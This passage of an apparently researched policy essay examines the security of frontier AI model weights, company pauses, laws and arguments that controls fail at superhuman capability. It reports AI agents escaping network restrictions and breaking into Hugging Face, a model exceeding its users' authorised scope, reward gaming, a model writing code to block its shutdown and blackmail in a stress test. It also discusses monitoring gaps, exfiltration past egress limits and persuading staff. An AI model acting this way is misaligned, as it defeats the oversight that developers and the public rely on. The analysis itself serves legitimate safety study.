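Nobody has published reliable figures for these probabilities or losses, so the example can't show how much any real company underspends. It does suggest that a company's own interest is enough to justify cheap measures such as hardware security keys, which cost little compared with the value of even a small reduction in risk. The gap matters most for expensive measures, such as rebuilding data centres to withstand attacks by a state. The Financial Times' report that both companies are at or just below SL3 fits this pattern, although SL4 and SL5 are also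 technically much harder to reach.

### How a race raises the cost of waiting

The $3 billion in the example may be mostly lost business. Suppose the company spends $0.8 billion on equipment and staff, and the work delays its next model by a month. If it has no close rival, most customers wait, and the delay costs it only $0.2 billion. The total is then $1 billion, less than the $1.2 billion it expects to save, so the company adopts the measure.

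If a rival releases an equally good model during that month and takes customers worth $2.2 billion, the same measure costs the company $3 billion. The company then declines it, even though the risk of theft and the equipment have not changed. The customers who switched still have a model to use, so society loses much less from their move than the company does.

If both companies accepted the same delay, neither would lose customers to the other, and each would be $0.2 billion better off. But either could gain far more by secretly breaking the agreement and releasing first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would be better off if they cooperated. An agreement to slow down therefore needs a way for each company to check on the other.

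### Anthropic's pledge to pause

With its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tried to bind itself before it faced this choice. Anthropic described the policy in 2025 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed the ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic could not meet it, Anthropic had to use equally strong temporary protections. If those failed too, it would delete the weights. If another model in training became as capable as the one it could not yet protect, Anthropic committed to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

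Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can already make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

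In its new policy, Anthropic promises to delay when a delay would do it little commercial harm. A company with a long lead loses few customers while it waits, and one whose rivals have all paid for strong safeguards doesn't have to fear a careless competitor. The policy contains no promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival has weak safeguards. Commercial pressure to continue is greatest in that situation, so a binding promise would matter most there.

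The change also affected security against states. Under the old policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research required at least the ASL-4 security standard, which was meant to prevent theft by states. The new policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry, but Anthropic says of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For such models, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security and keep central records of all critical development work. Anthropic gave up a promise about future models but, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, did not lower any protections it already had.

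### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, as RAND had said of SL5. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* relays a statement to Business Insider in which Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

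Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

For theft, the argument is only partly convincing. Anthropic is right that one company can't solve the problem, but securing one of two models still helps. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that at least one is stolen is 19 per cent. If both companies cut their risk to 4 per cent, that chance drops to about 8 per cent. If only one does, it drops to 13.6 per cent, which is almost half of the possible reduction. The reduction is smaller if thieves turn to the weaker company instead.

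The argument also favours Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders have reason to look for a check on it, and the company has an internal one. If Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its own contribution to a high overall risk is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. These requirements do constrain Anthropic, but people connected with the company still make the decision.

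An Anthropic employee defended the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in a personal post. The employee wrote that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but conceded that readers could easily have thought it was binding. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had called it binding more than a dozen times and had told the critic to hold the company to it. Both accounts can be true, because the written policy allowed revision while some of the people who worked under it described it as a firm promise. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is an oversimplification, but not wrong, to say that Anthropic reduced its commitments because of competition.

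In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. That freedom does not replace the pledge, because it leaves the decision to managers who will be under commercial pressure when they make it. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

The policy did some good while the pledge was in force. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better classifiers, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. Competition can raise standards when a safeguard is affordable and customers or governments notice which companies lack it.

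### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company shifted resources towards safety.

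OpenAI's reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. It used the time to isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount.

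The pause seems to have delayed OpenAI's products only briefly. According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, the company restarted its largest run on 28 August, and it announced GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating four days later. OpenAI was still competing despite the pause. At the August briefing, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance" and of the need to prepare for similar progress elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

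No rival is known to have stopped training in response. Anthropic also paused some work that summer, but it did so because of its own incidents, not under an agreement with OpenAI.

### The September pause and the shelved model

After a research model got past its network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that internal use of its frontier models had stopped and restarted along with their training.

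If a company spent $10 billion a year on research computing and could not use any of it for 11 days, or about 3 per cent of a year, it would waste about $300 million. OpenAI has not published its own figure, and it could have used some of the chips for other work. The larger cost would come from losing customers to a rival with a newer model.

During the pause, OpenAI tested whether its agents could break out, and some did. It said it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet unnoticed, and that it fixed the flaws before resuming. Outsiders have only partly checked this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

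The exercise also uncovered a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI reported the flaw. OpenAI paid for the search, but every site that installed the repair benefited, and a company that counts only its own losses leaves out this kind of benefit.

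That month, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. OpenAI lost any additional sales the model would have brought in, but nobody has published the amount. By November it was reporting safeguard tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had not abandoned this line of models.

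Commercial incentives probably helped here. A company that buys an agent to repair its software does not want it to alter other systems, so the defect made the model both more dangerous and less useful. After the July incident, OpenAI could also have lost customers and faced lawsuits if there had been another break-in. Commercial incentives do less to protect the model's weights, because customers notice when an agent exceeds its instructions but cannot tell how well its developer guards the weights. Nothing suggests that a rival held back a model because OpenAI did.

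### Anthropic's pauses

Some of Anthropic's interruptions came before its incidents became public. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

The same month, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

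If each engineer cost $1 million a year, 150 of them would cost $150 million a year. The missing features may have cost more. But Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The figure is unaudited and comes from one unnamed source. If it is roughly right, the security effort did not prevent very large sales, although they might have been larger without it.

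This is the best evidence that a company will accept a costly interruption before an embarrassing incident forces it to. Anthropic also had a commercial reason, since it believed Mythos would attract well-resourced attackers.

After Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins in July, it paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with its external hacking tests of unreleased models. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still awaited human review. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to look for these incidents, so one company's openness did influence the other, though this is weaker than one company pausing because the other did.

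### What growth and share sales change

OpenAI's sales appear to be about as large as Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources and an unaudited figure. A report six weeks earlier put the rate at just over $40 billion, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. If revenue is $70 billion a year, OpenAI would forgo about $580 million for each month it delayed a new model that would raise sales by a tenth.

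OpenAI is also raising money from investors, and The Business Times reports that it is preparing to go public. In September, it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation well above March's $852 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Investors who buy at that valuation expect rapid growth, which makes delay more expensive.

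But they also have more to lose from a theft. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, a fall of about 3.6 per cent would cost shareholders $50 billion, the loss at which the company in the earlier example would start to buy the measure. A planned share sale may strengthen the case for security if a theft would become public and investors would react that strongly. The sale does much less to discourage risks that investors can't see.

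### Calls for a common pace

In its August post, Anthropic said that a company can choose safety over speed in its own work, and that it had done so, but that stopping a race requires coordination between companies and governments. It called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible, and some of its leaders and many employees signed a letter supporting coordination. The mechanism would have to be verifiable because companies would be tempted to cheat, and lawful because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

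In a 12 September essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment.

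Evaluators cost much less than a delay, which is probably why the companies agreed on them first. Evaluators could still make a later agreement possible, because someone has to confirm that a company has stopped a training run it promised to stop. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, again called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah.

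Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. In his view, a company can slow down when it has a reason to, even if the rest of the industry does not.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused without any agreement, which lends this some support. Coordination could suit the leading companies as well, because a general slowdown might make it harder for others to catch up. But those companies mostly paused because of problems they had already found, and for between 11 days and a few months. Protection against the most capable states takes years to build, and a company that waited that long on its own would lose far more customers than one that paused for two weeks.

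## What laws and governments require

A law that requires the same security of competing companies can keep a careful one from losing customers to a less careful rival. By early December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force on protecting model weights, and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027. The US federal government relied mostly on voluntary agreements.

| Instrument | Companies covered | Attackers it names | Who checks | Maximum cost of a breach |
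|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | None in the duty itself | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | "Internal or external parties" | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation |
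| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | None | An auditor the company hires, and its own board | No legal penalty |

### Europe's duty to protect weights

Article 55 of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act does not define "adequate". A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details, and a company that signs it can use it to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

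Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, including insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others it expects. It must then adopt a list of measures or show that its alternatives work as well. The listed measures include a register of every place that holds the weights, background checks, and sandboxes to stop a model from taking its own weights. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one.

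The Code may be stricter on insiders than Anthropic's own standard, which excludes "sophisticated" insiders. Whether Anthropic complies could depend on how the Commission interprets "insider threats". The Code covers state attackers only if the company itself expects them, though a developer of a leading model could hardly claim not to.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent out information requests that month. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. The answers show only which measures a company claims to have. To learn whether those measures would stop an attacker, the Commission would have to use its stronger power to conduct its own evaluation of a model, or get the results of a realistic attempt to steal the weights.

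### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The developer chooses the measures, so the law makes the developer's commitments binding but sets no minimum standard. The developer may also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

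California requires a developer to report a theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If an intelligence service copied a model and ran it in secret, the developer might never have to report the theft, even if it knew. This is a large gap, because outsiders are unlikely to learn of a secret theft. The European Code requires signatories to report a serious breach of this kind within five days of learning about it.

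New York largely copied California's text but shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits from 2028, which neither of the other two states requires. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its framework, but if the framework leaves out government-backed attackers, the company can pass the audit without any protection against them.

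For a company with a yearly turnover of $70 billion, the maximum fine is $2.1 billion in Europe and $1 million in California, which equals about seven and a half minutes of sales. In the earlier illustration, a company needed another $1.8 billion a year in incentives to buy a measure that society would want. The maximum European fine would provide that incentive only if the company expected at least an 86 per cent chance of paying it each year. California's fine would make almost no difference, although a lawsuit could still damage the company's reputation.

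### Federal promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

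The accord deals mainly with what models do. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promised to monitor dangerous capabilities and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These promises address incidents like the one at Hugging Face and could help prevent a model from copying itself out of a company's systems. None of the accord's four layers mentions theft by people. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common auditor or test method, so each of the six companies could pass a different audit.

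The administration has since added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments, though the only penalty for missing them is political.

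The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government early access to some models. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered", and developers may give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order calls for protection against insiders and hackers while the government has this access, but it sets no security standard for the developers. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

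In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes that it creates a lot of official machinery. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, though the administration had not published the framework by mid-October. Export controls had already taken Fable 5 offline in June, which showed that the government could act against a company without a new law. In October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

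### Letters from Congress

In April, senators wrote to nine AI companies to find out how well they protect their model weights. The senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that they also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights. That number is a poor measure of insider risk, since it would have missed the OpenAI engineer arrested in October, whose alleged contacts were Saudi.

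The day after the accord, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (also called SpaceXAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna also asked what defences the companies had.

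Information about failed attempts would show who is trying to get the weights and how close they come, which the absence of any confirmed theft does not. But the companies can decline to answer a letter, and no reply to Khanna or the senators is publicly known. That could change in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe incoming leaders as eager to use subpoenas, which can compel an answer.

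### Bills that would go further

The bill that deals most directly with the theft of model weights would use the Pentagon's purchasing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it would cover companies that hold or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they or the developer of the model they use had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. These companies would have to report how they prevent the theft of weights and recertify this every 90 days. They would also have to report any incident that posed an acute national security risk within 72 hours. Unlike California's law, the bill would cover a theft that injured nobody. But it could miss a developer that doesn't sell to the Pentagon, which left Anthropic out of its May agreements with AI companies.

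Most of the other bills focus on testing. The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA a model for review before releasing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of three broader proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model.

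Tests of a model's abilities can show how much security it needs, but someone still has to check whether it has that security. Tests done only before release also come late, since a thief can steal the weights once training has produced them. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem by also requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but its definitions may be too narrow to cover the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

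### A public programme for SL5

Nevo argues that the government should help build the protection that companies lack the incentive to pay for. His proposed programme would run for two to three years under the White House. The NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA would give developers better tools for finding flaws in their code. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund methods for rewriting insecure software, and other agencies would release military techniques for making chips tamper-resistant.

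Data centres are the most expensive part. The government would start with small pilot sites that only run finished models, and these could also house a model in an emergency if it was found to be dangerous after training. It would then build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

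He also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every three months, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed staff credentials. Such attacks would be a much better test than an audit of documents. A commercial testing firm can't legally or practically imitate everything an intelligence service does.

Companies also need to know what foreign intelligence services are planning. Nevo proposes faster security clearances for key staff so that officials can share classified warnings. The idea has some support in Congress, where a November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends sharing threat information. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the government has already agreed to share information about distillation. Developers want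 protection from competition law so that they can share more with one another. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would grant that protection only to companies that regularly publish the weights of capable models after independent risk checks.

Nevo wants the tools to be ready but wouldn't require anyone to use them yet. This makes the programme easier to accept, because it doesn't slow any company down. But the government could spend the money and competing developers could still leave the strongest protections unused.

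### Cost, government access and ageing rules

Strict security would be hardest on smaller firms, which spread the same fixed costs over fewer sales. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting them. But California's revenue test could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model before it sells much. Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The spending test is sensible, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its sales. However, the draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting, which could benefit Anthropic.

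Government help is a harder problem, because the state may want the models for itself. The NSA runs hacking operations and also defends American systems, so it has an obvious use for a model that finds unknown flaws. If a company kept its weights in a government-owned data centre, it would be better protected from foreign spies but could find it harder to refuse its own government. Anthropic is already in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude. A public programme would need legal limits on what agencies may do with the models they protect, and Nevo's proposal doesn't set any.

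Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, almost three times the recent lag of China's best models behind American ones. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the standards institute NIST write voluntary standards against distillation, but MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that it sets no deadline for them. Vague words such as "adequate" last longer but leave companies and regulators to argue about their meaning. A law could instead name the attackers a company has to stop and let a technical body update the list of measures. That body would need steady staffing, but the government's AI testing centre had no permanent head in August, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack* (2026).

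### The gap that remains

None of these laws expressly requires a developer to stop a capable state. The Commission could decide that the European duty of "adequate" protection requires this for the strongest models, but Anthropic says no frontier developer can do it. A law that required SL5 today would in effect forbid companies to sell their best models over the internet.

Legislators could already require companies to introduce the SL3 controls, which take months to put in place, and to report every theft of weights, even if it harms nobody. Protection against a top-priority state operation would require chips and data centres that nobody has built, and no government has yet committed the money for Nevo's programme.

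## The argument that controls fail at superhuman capability

Anthropic says no frontier developer can yet stop a capable state from stealing its weights. Some people argue that no developer ever will be able to, because a model far more capable than humans would either escape any controls or attract an attacker who could break them.

The argument combines several claims. Attackers will spend more as models become more valuable, and AI will give weak attackers the skills of strong ones. The model may work against its own controls, staff may be persuaded or deceived, and encryption may weaken. Even if a company handles all of this, someone else will build an equivalent model. An attacker needs only one way in, so controls could still fail if one of these claims is wrong. But the claim about equivalent models supports a different conclusion, because a company that still has its model would only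 find that keeping it matters less.

### How much an attacker would spend

A more valuable model justifies spending more to steal it. If a state valued a model at $50 billion, a 10 per cent chance of stealing it would be worth $5 billion, five times the largest budget on RAND's scale.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls security against a superpower implausible, mainly because achieving it would be so slow and disruptive. Closing every route of attack could take years. At most American AI companies, Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these researchers would drive talent abroad, and the company would still have to move everyone else to an isolated site. The paper instead favors security that stops well-resourced terrorists and insiders who leak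 on principle.

A critic who used to work in formal security went further in an online debate. Another participant wanted protection that would make a top-priority Chinese operation fail 80 to 90 per cent of the time over two years. The critic replied that nobody could protect a file in daily use that well, and that RAND's list left out standard spying techniques. The critic also predicted that no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain rules. In the critic's experience, clients who asked for the highest assurance refused the measures it required and installed something weaker.

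The prediction about companies fits the evidence better than the claim of impossibility. Anthropic and OpenAI are at or just below SL3, and the next levels would slow their work. But nobody has built and tested an SL5 system, so neither side can show whether the 80 to 90 per cent target is achievable.

The defence also doesn't have to be unbeatable. A state can distil a model or train its own, so theft saves it only the time it would otherwise need to catch up. If that is half a year, a theft that takes a year to plan and carry out makes little sense. This reasoning is weaker if progress speeds up and a half-year lead comes to mean a large difference in ability.

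A state might also attack a model that it can't steal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that could give one of them dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They warn that extreme isolation would raise the risk of escalation, because a state that could no longer hack a data centre might consider bombing it.

### What the attack tests measured

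There is good evidence that AI makes weak attackers stronger. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, each of which required it to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

A real attack combines many such steps, so AISI also built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

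Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. At Mythos Preview's launch prices, using all of them would have cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. RAND's lone professional attacker has $10,000 and several weeks, so a single attempt was roughly within that attacker's means.

In a later round of tests, Mythos Preview finished the same network, "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts are too few to say how much Mythos Preview had improved on that network. But in three of ten attempts it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before.

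AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. That change raises the implied growth in task length from about 2.8 times a year to almost six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI thinks it is unclear whether they mark a new trend.

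The simulated networks were easy targets because AISI had already given the model access, nobody was defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes the same limits for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

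These results support the claim for companies with ordinary security. An amateur with such a model might now do what RAND expected of a professional. The results provide little evidence about a data centre with RAND's SL3 measures, where an intruder would have to get past a second approver and a monitored limit on outgoing data. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July, but it was not guarding frontier weights.

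### Whether a developer can repair faster than others attack

A developer has its newest model before anyone outside does, so it can use the model to search its own systems for flaws and repair them. Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI risk at Planned Obsolescence, thinks developers already have to rely on AI to find and fix flaws fast enough.

This advantage is greatest for small systems. If the only program that can read the weights has a few thousand lines of code, the company can have a model examine every line repeatedly, and can stop changing the code. It can't do the same for every operating system, driver and supplier's tool that its engineers use.

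An attacker needs only one flaw the developer missed, which is why RAND calls for several independent layers of defence. An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer has about a 6 per cent chance of getting through four and a 0.4 per cent chance of getting through eight. For a much better attacker, with an 80 per cent chance at each layer, those chances rise to 41 per cent and 17 per cent.

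Extra layers of control help even against a very strong attacker, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that is superhuman at finding software flaws might get through eight layers of software in an afternoon, but it would need different skills to get through a locked door.

The developer loses its head start if an outsider gets access to the new model, as happened with Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, and it never has one if the new model is the attacker.

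### A model that works against its controls

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute makes the broadest case, arguing that people could not control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than they are. Control in his sense requires much more than keeping a file secret, because people have to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

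He gives three reasons. Control is a contest in which a superintelligence would be faster and better at strategy than humans. Even a cooperative superintelligence would think too quickly and in too much depth for human instructions to mean much. Competing companies will also keep handing more decisions to their models.

Aguirre illustrates the gap in speed with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the company's rate. An eight-hour day for the executive is 400 hours, or ten working weeks, for the staff. If the staff ask a question in the morning and get an answer after lunch, they have spent about five weeks without guidance.

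Clark (2025) infers in *Import AI 435* that people could survive such systems and still lose their power to them. Aguirre argues that this makes a race for superintelligence self-defeating, because the winner would not control it for long.

In Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the best humans. Today's models don't fully match that description. Mythos 5 may come close to the best humans at finding software flaws, but its agents still fail at tasks such as getting a phone number.

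Some models have nevertheless resisted control in tests. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* describes a 2025 stress test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote code to block an attempt to shut it down. In a safety test that year, an Anthropic model tried to blackmail the person who was going to replace it. Researchers designed both tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would. The break-ins of 2026 are better evidence because nobody staged them to see whether a model would escape.

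A developer can slow its model down by running fewer copies, delaying their actions and making them wait for approval, which weakens Aguirre's point about speed. The executive in his example is helpless only because the staff are allowed to act without waiting for an answer. But waiting makes the model less useful, and the developer may lose customers to a rival that lets its own model act freely. Competition is therefore the strongest of Aguirre's reasons for expecting controls to fail. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause is the kind of behaviour he predicts.

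Aguirre concedes that a safe route might exist in theory. Developers would have to expand each system's abilities gradually and prove mathematically that it behaves as intended, which would reverse almost everything the industry now does. His claim is therefore partly a forecast about what companies will choose.

### Controls that don't require outthinking the model

Some controls work the same way however intelligent the attacker is. For example, a computer without a network cable can't send data over a wired connection, and an egress limit slows the transfer of a large file by the same amount whoever is sending it.

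A very capable model would look for a way around the limit. It might compress the file or find a connection that the company forgot to measure. It might also send something smaller, such as a weaker copy of itself or a description of an important training method, which might fit in an email.

Isolation can also fail because the people who built it misunderstood their own equipment, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found in 2026. A superhuman model would be better than people at finding such mistakes, so it would help to have another strong model look for them first and people do the final check.

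For a commercial developer, the main objection to isolation is that it slows research and keeps the model away from online customers. Physical isolation therefore works well for a model that a company is willing to keep to itself while it tests the model's capabilities, but it doesn't protect a model the company sells.

### Persuading or deceiving the staff

People still have to talk to an isolated model. In a June 2026 preprint from AISI and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

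The donation result is better evidence than a survey of opinions because people gave real money. But a donation is legal and costs the donor little, while an engineer who released the weights would risk prison. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a model could talk someone into a small favour than that it could persuade an engineer to release the weights illegally.

A small favour may be enough, because an engineer who believes that a request is a routine repair doesn't need a motive to approve it. Others may need no persuading, and Hendrycks and colleagues point to people who believe that everyone should have access to the technology or that AIs should be free. They quote Rich Sutton, co-author of a leading AI textbook, as saying that "we should not resist succession". They also describe how officials in another country could pressure a visiting researcher to reveal secrets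 before letting them leave.

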